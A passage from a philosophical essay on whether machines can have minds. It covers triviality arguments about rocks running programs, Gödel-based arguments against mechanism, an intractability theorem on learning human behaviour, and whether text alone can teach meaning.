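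Putnam had anticipated an objection based on what would have happened in other circumstances. He answered that such claims depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, which he considered even vaguer than the idea of running a program. Chalmers replies that he is asking for a regularity that holds in all situations, or perhaps nearly all, as a law of nature does, and that this doesn't involve comparing worlds. If masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some accident in their surroundings, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

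### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then shows that two modest assumptions about the rock are enough to get around these objections. The first is that it contains a *clock*, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states regardless of what happens around it. The second is that it contains a *dial*, which is any part that stays at whatever setting it has. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain some sort of clock, and marks on the rock's surface could serve as a dial. We can now match the machine's states to combinations of clock states and dial settings.

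| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock alternates between A and B, even if a cloud passes over. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D. All four rules hold as long as the clock keeps running, including the rules for states the rock never enters. The method works for any automaton without inputs, so Chalmers concedes that a rock with a clock and a dial runs every such automaton.

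He concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind. They can only follow a fixed series of states that ends in a loop, or one of several such series. A person could have done otherwise if the world had gone slightly differently, whereas a wind-up toy or a videotape of the person's life could not.

Machines with inputs can branch. Each of their rules has the form (I, S) → (S′, O), which means that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. To run such a machine, a system must have states, inputs and outputs that correspond to the machine's so that *every* rule holds, including rules that a particular run never uses. A rock with a clock fails this test because the clock ticks the same way whatever the input is.

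Even so, Chalmers finds another way for a system to count too easily as running a program. If the system has an *input memory*, a part that records every input so far, two different histories never lead to the same physical state, so we can give each history whatever label the machine's rules require. The device that always answers zero therefore does run the program that tests for primes, provided it also has a dial and a recorder. Likewise, two people who behaved alike would run the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, but he thinks we must accept it if we describe minds with machines of this type.

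### States with parts

The cheating works because each state of these automata is a single item with no inner structure, so we can group physical states however we like. Chalmers therefore uses what he calls combinatorial state automata. Each state of such a machine is a list of values, one for each component, and the rules set each component's next value from the present values of the others and the input. A physical system runs the machine only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values.

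Suppose a machine has two components, each at 0 or 1, that swap values at every step. From (0, 1) it goes to (1, 0), then back to (0, 1). If we ignore the components, this is the alternating machine again, and the warming rock matches its trace. But to run the machine in Chalmers's sense, the rock would need two regions that swap values in the same way. They would have to do so from all four starting points, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), where nothing changes. Nothing about a rock warming in the sun makes its regions behave like this, whereas a neuron's next state does depend on the states of the neurons connected to it.

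Cheating is still possible in principle if every component records the previous state of all the components. But a system with *n* components would then grow *n* times larger at every step. With three components, it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size after 100 steps. A system that faked a brain this way would be larger than the universe after matching only a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

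Chalmers thinks that these monsters should not count as running the program even if they could exist, so he regards his definition as incomplete. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but does not work out the details. He also worries that his definition excludes too much. Ordinary computers use virtual memory, which can move a value between physical locations, so no fixed region corresponds to that value. But if he drops the demand for separate regions altogether, the easy cheating becomes possible again.

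### Searle's deeper objection

Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that walls run WordStar, but he thought the real problem would remain. In his view, nothing is a computer in itself, because computation depends on someone who treats physical states as symbols. He compares computers with chairs. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it doesn't function as one unless someone uses or regards it as a chair. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed Searle's book on the subject for The New York Review of Books in 1993, found the negative conclusions persuasive. He pointed out that a person doing long division mechanically at least knows that he is following rules, while a machine only obeys the laws of physics.

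Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose among several descriptions of a system, since most systems run more than one automaton. But the observer does not decide whether a given description is true. One of Searle's own examples supports Chalmers. Searle admits that we explain what a computer did when he pressed a key by saying that it was running one text editor, vi, and not another, emacs. He likens this to explaining how a book begins by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But from the explanation about vi we can also work out what would have happened if he had pressed a different key, which we could not do from any description of the wall as running vi.

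Searle even allows that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a run of vi. He only denies that this would make it a computation. A functionalist can agree not to call it one, because functionalism depends on the pattern of causes, whatever it is called. Searle would then say that the pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. This brings back the dispute about causal powers, which is no longer about the rock.

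Another objection is to Chalmers's reliance on what a system *would* do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system goes through the trace of a program's run over a limited time. If two systems go through the same states, why should only one have a mind, just because of things that neither does? The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar question in 1989. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a machine changes what the machine would have done with another input, but it seems odd that this could end a conscious experience.

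The objection has much less force against reliable competence, because an ability consists partly in what a system would do in other cases, but it is a serious difficulty for conscious experience. Chalmers replies only that these unrealised possibilities are part of computational organisation, and says that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

### Later definitions

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have defended the computational theory of mind against charges of this kind. Several of them add requirements that Chalmers did not.

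| Requirement | Why the rock fails | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: the physical states in one group must resemble one another. | The groups bring together arbitrarily different states. | Someone has to say which resemblances count. |
| Semantic: the states must represent something. | The rock's states are not about anything. | If every state that carries information is a representation, the rock's states may qualify. |
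| Mechanistic: the system must have parts whose function is to process something according to rules. | Its parts have no such function. | The functions must not depend on how we choose to interpret the system. |
| Simplicity: simpler interpretations are better. | The grouping looks like a long list with no pattern. | A ranking may not say how simple is simple enough. |

The semantic requirement is popular among philosophers of mind, and Jerry Fodor summed it up as "no computation without representation". It is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain meaning through computation, because it requires a system's states to have meaning before the system can compute. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account avoids this problem. It also makes sense of errors. On this account, a broken calculator that gives the wrong sum has failed to add, whereas on a pure mapping account it has successfully computed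 something else.

The simplicity requirement comes from *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), which also requires that inputs to the abstract machine correspond to things one could do to the physical system. The simplicity requirement fits well with Jack Copeland's 1996 point that whoever maps the rock to a program must first work out what the program does and then label the rock's states to match. People use a computer to forecast the weather because they don't already know the answer, and they can't learn it from the rock.

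One can also accept that everything computes everything. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* argues that computational descriptions would still not be trivial, because we can have principled reasons to prefer one true description of a system to another. This may be enough for computer science, but it doesn't help functionalism. If the rock really runs the program for a mind, and running that program is enough to have a mind, then the rock has one even if we have good reasons to describe it in some other way.

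A remaining complaint is that philosophers chose some of these requirements to save the theory. The complaint has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that avoiding the conclusion that everything computes everything is a major motive for rejecting the simple mapping account. But adjusting a definition to exclude a clear counterexample is a fault only when the adjustment has no other support. Chalmers's demand that a program's rules hold for other inputs has plenty of other support, since programmers test their work by trying different inputs, and a program that gave the right answer only once would count as broken. The demand for separate regions has less support, as virtual memory shows, and the suggested rule about uniform mechanisms has little purpose so far except to exclude the counterexamples.

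How well the charge succeeds therefore depends on what "runs" means. On the simple mapping account, line 2 is close to true, and the rock is a good reason to reject line 1. On Chalmers's account, line 2 is false, so the rock no longer counts against line 1. His account also narrows line 1 from anything whose history someone could match to a program to systems with separate parts that would affect one another in the right way under every input. Putnam's argument forced functionalists to add this requirement to the theory. One can test whether a physical system meets it by changing an input or a component and seeing what follows. Whether a system that passes the test has a mind is a further question, which Chalmers calls the harder part.

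## Mathematical proofs that machines cannot match human minds

Searle and Putnam asked when an object counts as running a program. Other critics accept that computers run programs, but argue that no program, or none that anyone could find, would do everything a human mind does. Two of these arguments take the form of mathematical proofs, so we can check line by line whether the reasoning also applies elsewhere. Both concern reliable competence, the first in mathematics and the second in human behaviour generally. The physicist Roger Penrose, who gave the best-known version of the first argument, also thinks that mathematical competence depends on conscious understanding.

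### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules for deriving statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about whole numbers that a given system cannot prove, provided the system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic. He gave every formula and proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. The unprovable statement, called the system's Gödel sentence, or G for short, amounts to "This system has no proof of this sentence."

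Suppose the system proved G, the statement that the system has no proof of G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation that the system can carry out, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which means G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas built an argument about minds on this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. In outline it runs:

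1. A machine that reasons by fixed rules is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
2. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
3. So the mathematician is not that machine.

Lucas thought he could repeat this for any machine proposed as a model of his mind, and he concluded that the mind is not a machine.

### Turing's and Whiteley's replies

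Alan Turing had answered an argument of this kind eleven years earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. But he pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once.

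Lucas had a good answer to this last remark. If the mind is a machine, it is some particular machine, so he only has to show for each machine in turn that the mind is not that one, rather than beat them all at once.

Turing's main point was harder to answer, and in 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave it a concrete form. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but anyone else can assert it consistently, and so can a computer. If a Gödel sentence shows that a machine lacks an ability that Lucas has, then Whiteley's sentence shows that Lucas lacks an ability that a pocket calculator with a text display could have. Nobody thinks this makes Lucas's mind inferior to the calculator. The only reason he can't consistently assert the sentence is that it is about him, and a machine's Gödel sentence is about the machine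 in much the same way.

A defender of Lucas can object that Whiteley's sentence is not comparable to G. G is a statement of arithmetic with an exact meaning, while Whiteley's sentence uses the everyday words "consistently" and "assert" and resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which may not state anything. Because of this difference, Whiteley did not prove that people have a limit of Gödel's kind. But Lucas needed to show that people have no such limit, and showing that machines have one is not enough.

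The problem is in line 2, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. Putnam noted in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent, and even experts can be wrong about this. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms that he took to be basic laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that they led to a contradiction. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. A mathematician who claimed in 1900 to see that the Gödel sentence for Frege's system was true would therefore have been wrong.

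### Consistency and certainty

Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that they withdraw one of the claims when they notice, and don't go on to believe everything. He compared their lapses to the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and so did not hold mathematicians to the perfect consistency he required of machines. His description fits people, but it would also fit a program that guesses, sometimes contradicts itself and corrects its mistakes. Turing had made this point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that we cannot learn from the theorems how much intelligence a machine could show if it were not expected to be infallible.

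Penrose's 1994 version was more careful. He argued that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) that they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. They might still use one whose soundness they can't know, or one they can't recognise as their own. Penrose thought this implausible, partly because natural selection would have had to give our ancestors an unrecognisable procedure for advanced mathematics long before anyone had a use for it. He concluded instead that the brain relies on some physical process that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that on this view thinking might still be computation in some sense, but of a kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot perform.

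Penrose also gave a version in which a mathematician who is certain that her own methods are sound supposes that she is a particular machine, and arrives at a contradiction. He attributed the contradiction to the supposition about the machine. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the certainty alone leads to a contradiction. In a simplified form, let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", and suppose the mathematician is certain that everything she believes is true. She can reason that if she believed S, it would be true, and then she would not believe it. She concludes that she does not believe S. But that is what S says, so she has proved S and now believes it.

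None of these steps involves a machine. If the contradiction proved that the mathematician is not a machine, it would equally prove that she is not a mind of Penrose's non-computational kind. Penrose answered that he needed the certainty only for simple statements of arithmetic, which would exclude S unless the believer was a machine. With that restriction, the argument no longer applies equally to both cases, but a mathematician in Frege's position would have been wrong about arithmetic too, so even the restricted certainty is hard to justify.

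None of these replies shows that the mind *is* a machine. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it.

People now apply the same kind of reasoning to language models. In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft by an independent researcher, Buono (2026) argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive system with finitely many symbols and rules has at least one true statement about its own limits that it cannot derive. Buono mistakenly assumes that a computer can always decide whether such a system can derive a statement by listing the system's derivations. The computer will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. I also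 doubt that a language model is consistent, since it writes sentences without proving them and sometimes contradicts itself.

Even if the result held, it would give no reason to think that a language model understands less than people do, because people would share the limit. Buono applies the result to legal systems, economic models and the scientific method as well as to AI, and lists, as one objection to answer, that humans are also finite and so have the same limit.

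### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, disagree with Penrose about the mind. They assume that human thinking *is* a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They argue that nobody could find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, a source that produces pairs of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that no one has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, such that

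Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the subset that would be human-like in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that A picks a human-like behaviour when *s* is drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by blind guessing, and ε(n) is the small margin by which A must beat guessing. The number *n* measures the information needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

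Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001, A needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, but its probability of doing so, δ(n), must not shrink too fast either.

Even so, van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is *intractable*. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

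The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string of *n* zeros and ones together with a single digit, the answer, which is also 0 or 1. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program, no larger than a limit *k*, always gives the right answer.
- No program of that size is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. This is barely better than tossing a coin when *n* is large.

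The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem of finding out which case holds is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. As Guerzhoy notes, intractability results like these depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

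Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method, M. van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a human behaviour.
2. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats coin-tossing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

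If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find a useful one in one of the attempts. If no program beats chance, M cannot find a useful one. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Because that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues infer that M cannot exist.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a single capacity such as language or reasoning. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say rigorous tests will reveal that these systems err in an enormous number of situations. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because anyone who makes that claim would need a tractable way of building it.

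### The same proof about photographs

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour. He replaces the human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The same proof, word for word, then implies that no machine can tractably learn to label the photographs. But in 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network that labelled them far better than chance.

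One could still argue that the network succeeded at an intractable task, perhaps because the collection is limited. Guerzhoy answers this with a simpler task, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to add up the brightness values and divide by their number, whatever the size of the image.

| | Human behaviour | ImageNet | Brightness |
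|---|---|---|---|
| Situation *s* | anything a person might face | a photograph | an image |
| Behaviour *b* | what a person might do | the correct label | "above" or "below" |
| Can a machine learn it better than chance? | disputed | yes, in practice | yes, easily |

The objection also helps locate the flaw in the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, they define D as the distribution of human behaviour, and M only has to learn from that. But the first step of the reduction gives M examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may be unrelated to human behaviour. M might fail on these and still learn human behaviour very well. The argument is like claiming that nobody can learn French from examples because anyone who could would also be able to learn every secret code that way.

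According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the proof requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". The reduction is correct with this requirement, but the theorem is then about a machine that can learn any pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are not learnable. The conclusion about people therefore needs another premise, that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of these patterns.

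That premise is far from obvious, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people almost never make illegal moves in recorded chess games, and most random strings of letters are not things a person would say. Learning methods can exploit this kind of structure. Convolutional neural networks, the type that Krizhevsky and his colleagues used, detect the same local patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs well. Computer scientists call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. It is not known whether an equally suitable inductive bias exists for human behaviour, but the theorem does not rule one out.

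Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar complaint about an illustration accompanying the proof, in which a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations. He argues that reasoning from such a number would also show that a phone's autocorrect can't beat chance. He compares this reasoning to creationist arguments that count all possible proteins and ignore how closely the ones that work resemble each other. This is a good answer to the illustration, but Gyges is wrong to treat the theorem as a counting argument. The formal proof relies on the reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, so one has to find the fault there, as Guerzhoy does.

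### Possible defences

van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the objection, which came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had printed their theorem. Their paper does suggest one way to break the parity. They distinguish narrow tasks such as chess from human thinking, which can bring any belief to bear on any new problem. Labelling photographs is a narrow task, so perhaps it is learnable while human behaviour is not. This may be true, but the proof makes no use of the difference. A proof that did would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one.

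Another defence relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Van Rooij and colleagues think a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. The record of human behaviour could then include people working through procedures that scramble their input so thoroughly that no learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and notes that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps on paper. If the data leave out something essential, prediction may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random key.

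Children are another parallel case. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation, so a child's brain is a computational system, and it learns to behave like other people partly by observing them. They could reply that evolution has given children a head start, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with a similar head start built in. If the theorem excluded every such method, it would be hard to explain how children learn. Children's success shows that some learner with the right starting point can succeed, but not that engineers will find one.

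In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy uses evolution to question whether making a human-like system could be intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If no physical process can tractably do this, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened there, and he finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

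Intractability concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so evolution's single success on one planet, after billions of years, does not show that the problem is tractable. Evolution also did not have to learn from a record of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia does, so evolution's success is weak evidence about what a machine can learn from such a record.

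## Whether text alone can teach meaning

The Ingenia theorem was about learning from records of every kind of human behaviour. An earlier and better-known argument, made by Bender and Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. NLU stands for natural language understanding, and by "understanding" they mean grasp of meaning.

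### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They describe this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent*, the purpose for which a speaker can use the expression. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened, and a listener understands her if he can work out that intent from her words. Text contains expressions but no communicative intents, so a system that receives only text can't learn how they pair up.

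In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

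The octopus does well at small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks how his turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes that whoever wrote the reply meant something by it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar message.

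Bender and Koller make the same point about computer programs. Suppose a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, but never from what any of the programs do when they run. If someone then asks it to run a program, it has no basis for an answer. They agree that this test is ridiculously unfair, and say this is because the training data leave out what the programs mean.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. A person who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because the definitions are in Chinese too. *Grounding* is whatever connects words to something other than words.

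Searle assumed that the answers from his room were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's answers will eventually go wrong, so experiments can test part of their argument. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that Bender and Koller also expected that a model trained on text alone could not do arithmetic, and that in 2023 another group taught small language models to add. That prediction was wrong, but the octopus may still not understand words such as "coconut".

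### Colour without sight

Critics answer that the argument proves too much, because people also learn a great deal from words alone. It seems to rely on a principle like this:

1. Nobody who learns a word only through other words grasps its meaning.
2. A language model learns every word only through other words.
3. So a language model does not grasp the meaning of any word.

If words alone can't teach meaning, then someone blind from birth, who learns the word "yellow" only through other words, doesn't grasp what it means. No living historian saw the fall of Constantinople and no physicist has seen a quark, yet there are experts on both.

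John Locke would have accepted the consequence for colour, because he concluded that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words. *Aligning sensations* quotes the story from which he drew this conclusion, published in 1690. A studious blind man boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that participants first named the usual colours of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants, but nearly all the sighted ones, said that bananas were yellow. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and two books to match less often.

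The participants then imagined finding unknown objects on a remote island, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices that sprayed chemicals. They judged how likely the next object of each kind was to have the same colour. Although half of the blind participants had missed a simple fact about bananas, as a group they knew how colour works and again reasoned much as the sighted participants did, this time about objects nobody had ever seen.

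Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 man-made objects would have. They used a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained exclusively on text. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped only one object do its job, as with a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual.

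The table shows how closely the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking of the objects and 0 means no relation. The last column compares the *difference* in colours within each pair.

| | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
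| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (could be chance) |

All the groups gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Blind participants often explained this by the maker's intentions, such as wanting to grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for instruction manuals began "Most I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. But the answers suggest that text contains a lot of information about how things look.

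Locke could reply that none of these participants knows what yellow looks like. That is true, and it matters if understanding a colour word requires an inner state like a sighted person's. Bender and Koller can't give this reply, because they define understanding as working out what a speaker intends. If a sighted colleague asks a blind woman whether the yellow folder has arrived, she knows what he wants to find out, even though she can't pick out the folder by its colour, just as the octopus can't pick out a coconut. So being unable to pick something out doesn't show that a person doesn't understand the word for it.

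### Where new words attach

Sceptics can reject the comparison by pointing out that a blind person has a body, four other senses and a life among other people. She has peeled bananas and held folders, and she knows what it is for someone to notice something that she hasn't. When she learns the word "yellow", she adds it to a vocabulary that already has thousands of connections to the world, whereas the octopus's vocabulary has none.

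There is good evidence for this difference. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that, when describing objects and animals, blind people listed about 1.5 times fewer visual features than sighted people, but about 1.2 times more features of certain other kinds, including object shapes and animal sounds. Knowledge from words also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

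Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learned an object's name from someone attending to it with them but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings support the claim that children need other people to learn language. They are weaker evidence about text, because television offers pictures as well as form. They also tell us little about machines, which learn to write grammatical German from the kind of passive exposure that didn't teach the children.

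The difference between the blind woman and the octopus is real, but the sceptic has to give up line 1 to use it. Touch and hearing offer nothing that resembles colour, as Hauptman and colleagues note, so words must have taught the blind participants most of what they knew about it. The sceptic's claim that words can't teach the meaning of a word now applies only to a learner with no grounding anywhere.

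This is closer to Bender and Koller's original conclusion, which was about systems trained on *nothing but* form, so blind people are not a counterexample to it. But the octopus was supposed to fail with the catapult because it had never come across a rope or a coconut, and that is no longer a sufficient reason. The argument now depends on the octopus having no grounding for any word.

The weaker claim also raises the question of how much grounding is enough. Bender and Koller allow that even a very small amount might help. Some colleagues pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to recognise these tests could conceivably learn what Java means, and called this "partial grounding". If a small amount of grounding can let a system learn meaning from a large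 amount of text, we can conclude little from the argument about any system that has even a little grounding.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

A more radical reply is that meaning depends much less on grounding than the octopus story assumes. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that words get much of their meaning from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be bigger than a house, and ants might use scented ones. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so they conclude that acquaintance with the things a word refers to can't determine its meaning.

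They also point to words and phrases that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine", which we understand well enough to explain why nobody can build one. Another of their examples is the equation *f = ma*. Most people who use it mainly know how force, mass and acceleration are related, and can say little about what force and mass ultimately are.

A text-trained model could pick up such relations because people with concepts wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours are similar. In another, a few examples of grounding were enough for models to match their concepts to the real things, which suggests that models may not need much grounding.

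Translation provides further evidence, because researchers have matched the words of two languages by comparing patterns in separate bodies of text, with no dictionary or example translations. This weakens the lesson of Harnad's Chinese dictionary, since an English speaker with enough Chinese text and the right method could learn which words correspond to "rope" and "coconut". Bender and Koller say that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if the systems became as accurate as ordinary translation programs. They respond by accepting a surprising consequence, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language.

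Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, important for some words and absent for others, and don't claim that relations are all there is to meaning. They agree that the octopus lacks part of what people know about coconuts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even accounts that locate meaning in inference require some interaction with the world. Inferences between sentences don't include the step from perception to language, as when a person sees a cat and thinks "this is a cat," or the step from language to action, as when the person then opens the door for it.

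### The ant's interpretation

If meaning consisted only of relations, two sets of things related in the same way would give words the same meaning. *Large Language Models Understanding* turns this thought into an argument that language models understand nothing, which it calls an "ambiguity barrier". The paper imagines an intelligent, talking ant whose world is so unlike ours that it shares none of our concepts. The argument then runs:

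1. The ant's community could have exactly as many concepts as ours, with one word for each.
2. Its words could follow one another with the same probabilities as ours.
3. Which sounds or letters stand for a concept is arbitrary, so the ants could use our words.
4. Text from the two communities would then look the same, and a model trained on it could not tell whether a word had our meaning or the ants'.
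5. So the model's words have no definite meaning for it.

This is easy to imagine with a tiny vocabulary. Suppose our text reads "day, night, day, night", and the ants use "day" for being outside the nest and "night" for being inside it. A reader couldn't tell from the text whether the words have our meanings or the ants', because a pattern this short fits almost anything, as with the states of the warming rock.

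Real text is much harder to match. What the ants mean by "seven" must be what they get when they "add" what they mean by "three" and "four", and it must also be "prime" and "odd" in their senses. Anything that passed every such test in a whole library of mathematics would be hard to distinguish from the number seven. The paper supports line 2 with the principle that what exists is possible, but this shows only that a community with *our* concepts can produce our text. By the paper's own account, the probabilities of words depend partly on the meanings of the concepts and the relations between them. The paper therefore needs to prove that a community with entirely different concepts could produce the same probabilities.

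The argument would also imply that nobody knows what anyone else means, because the paper requires only that the match between the two communities be possible, "no matter how small the probability might be". In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at the rabbit doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

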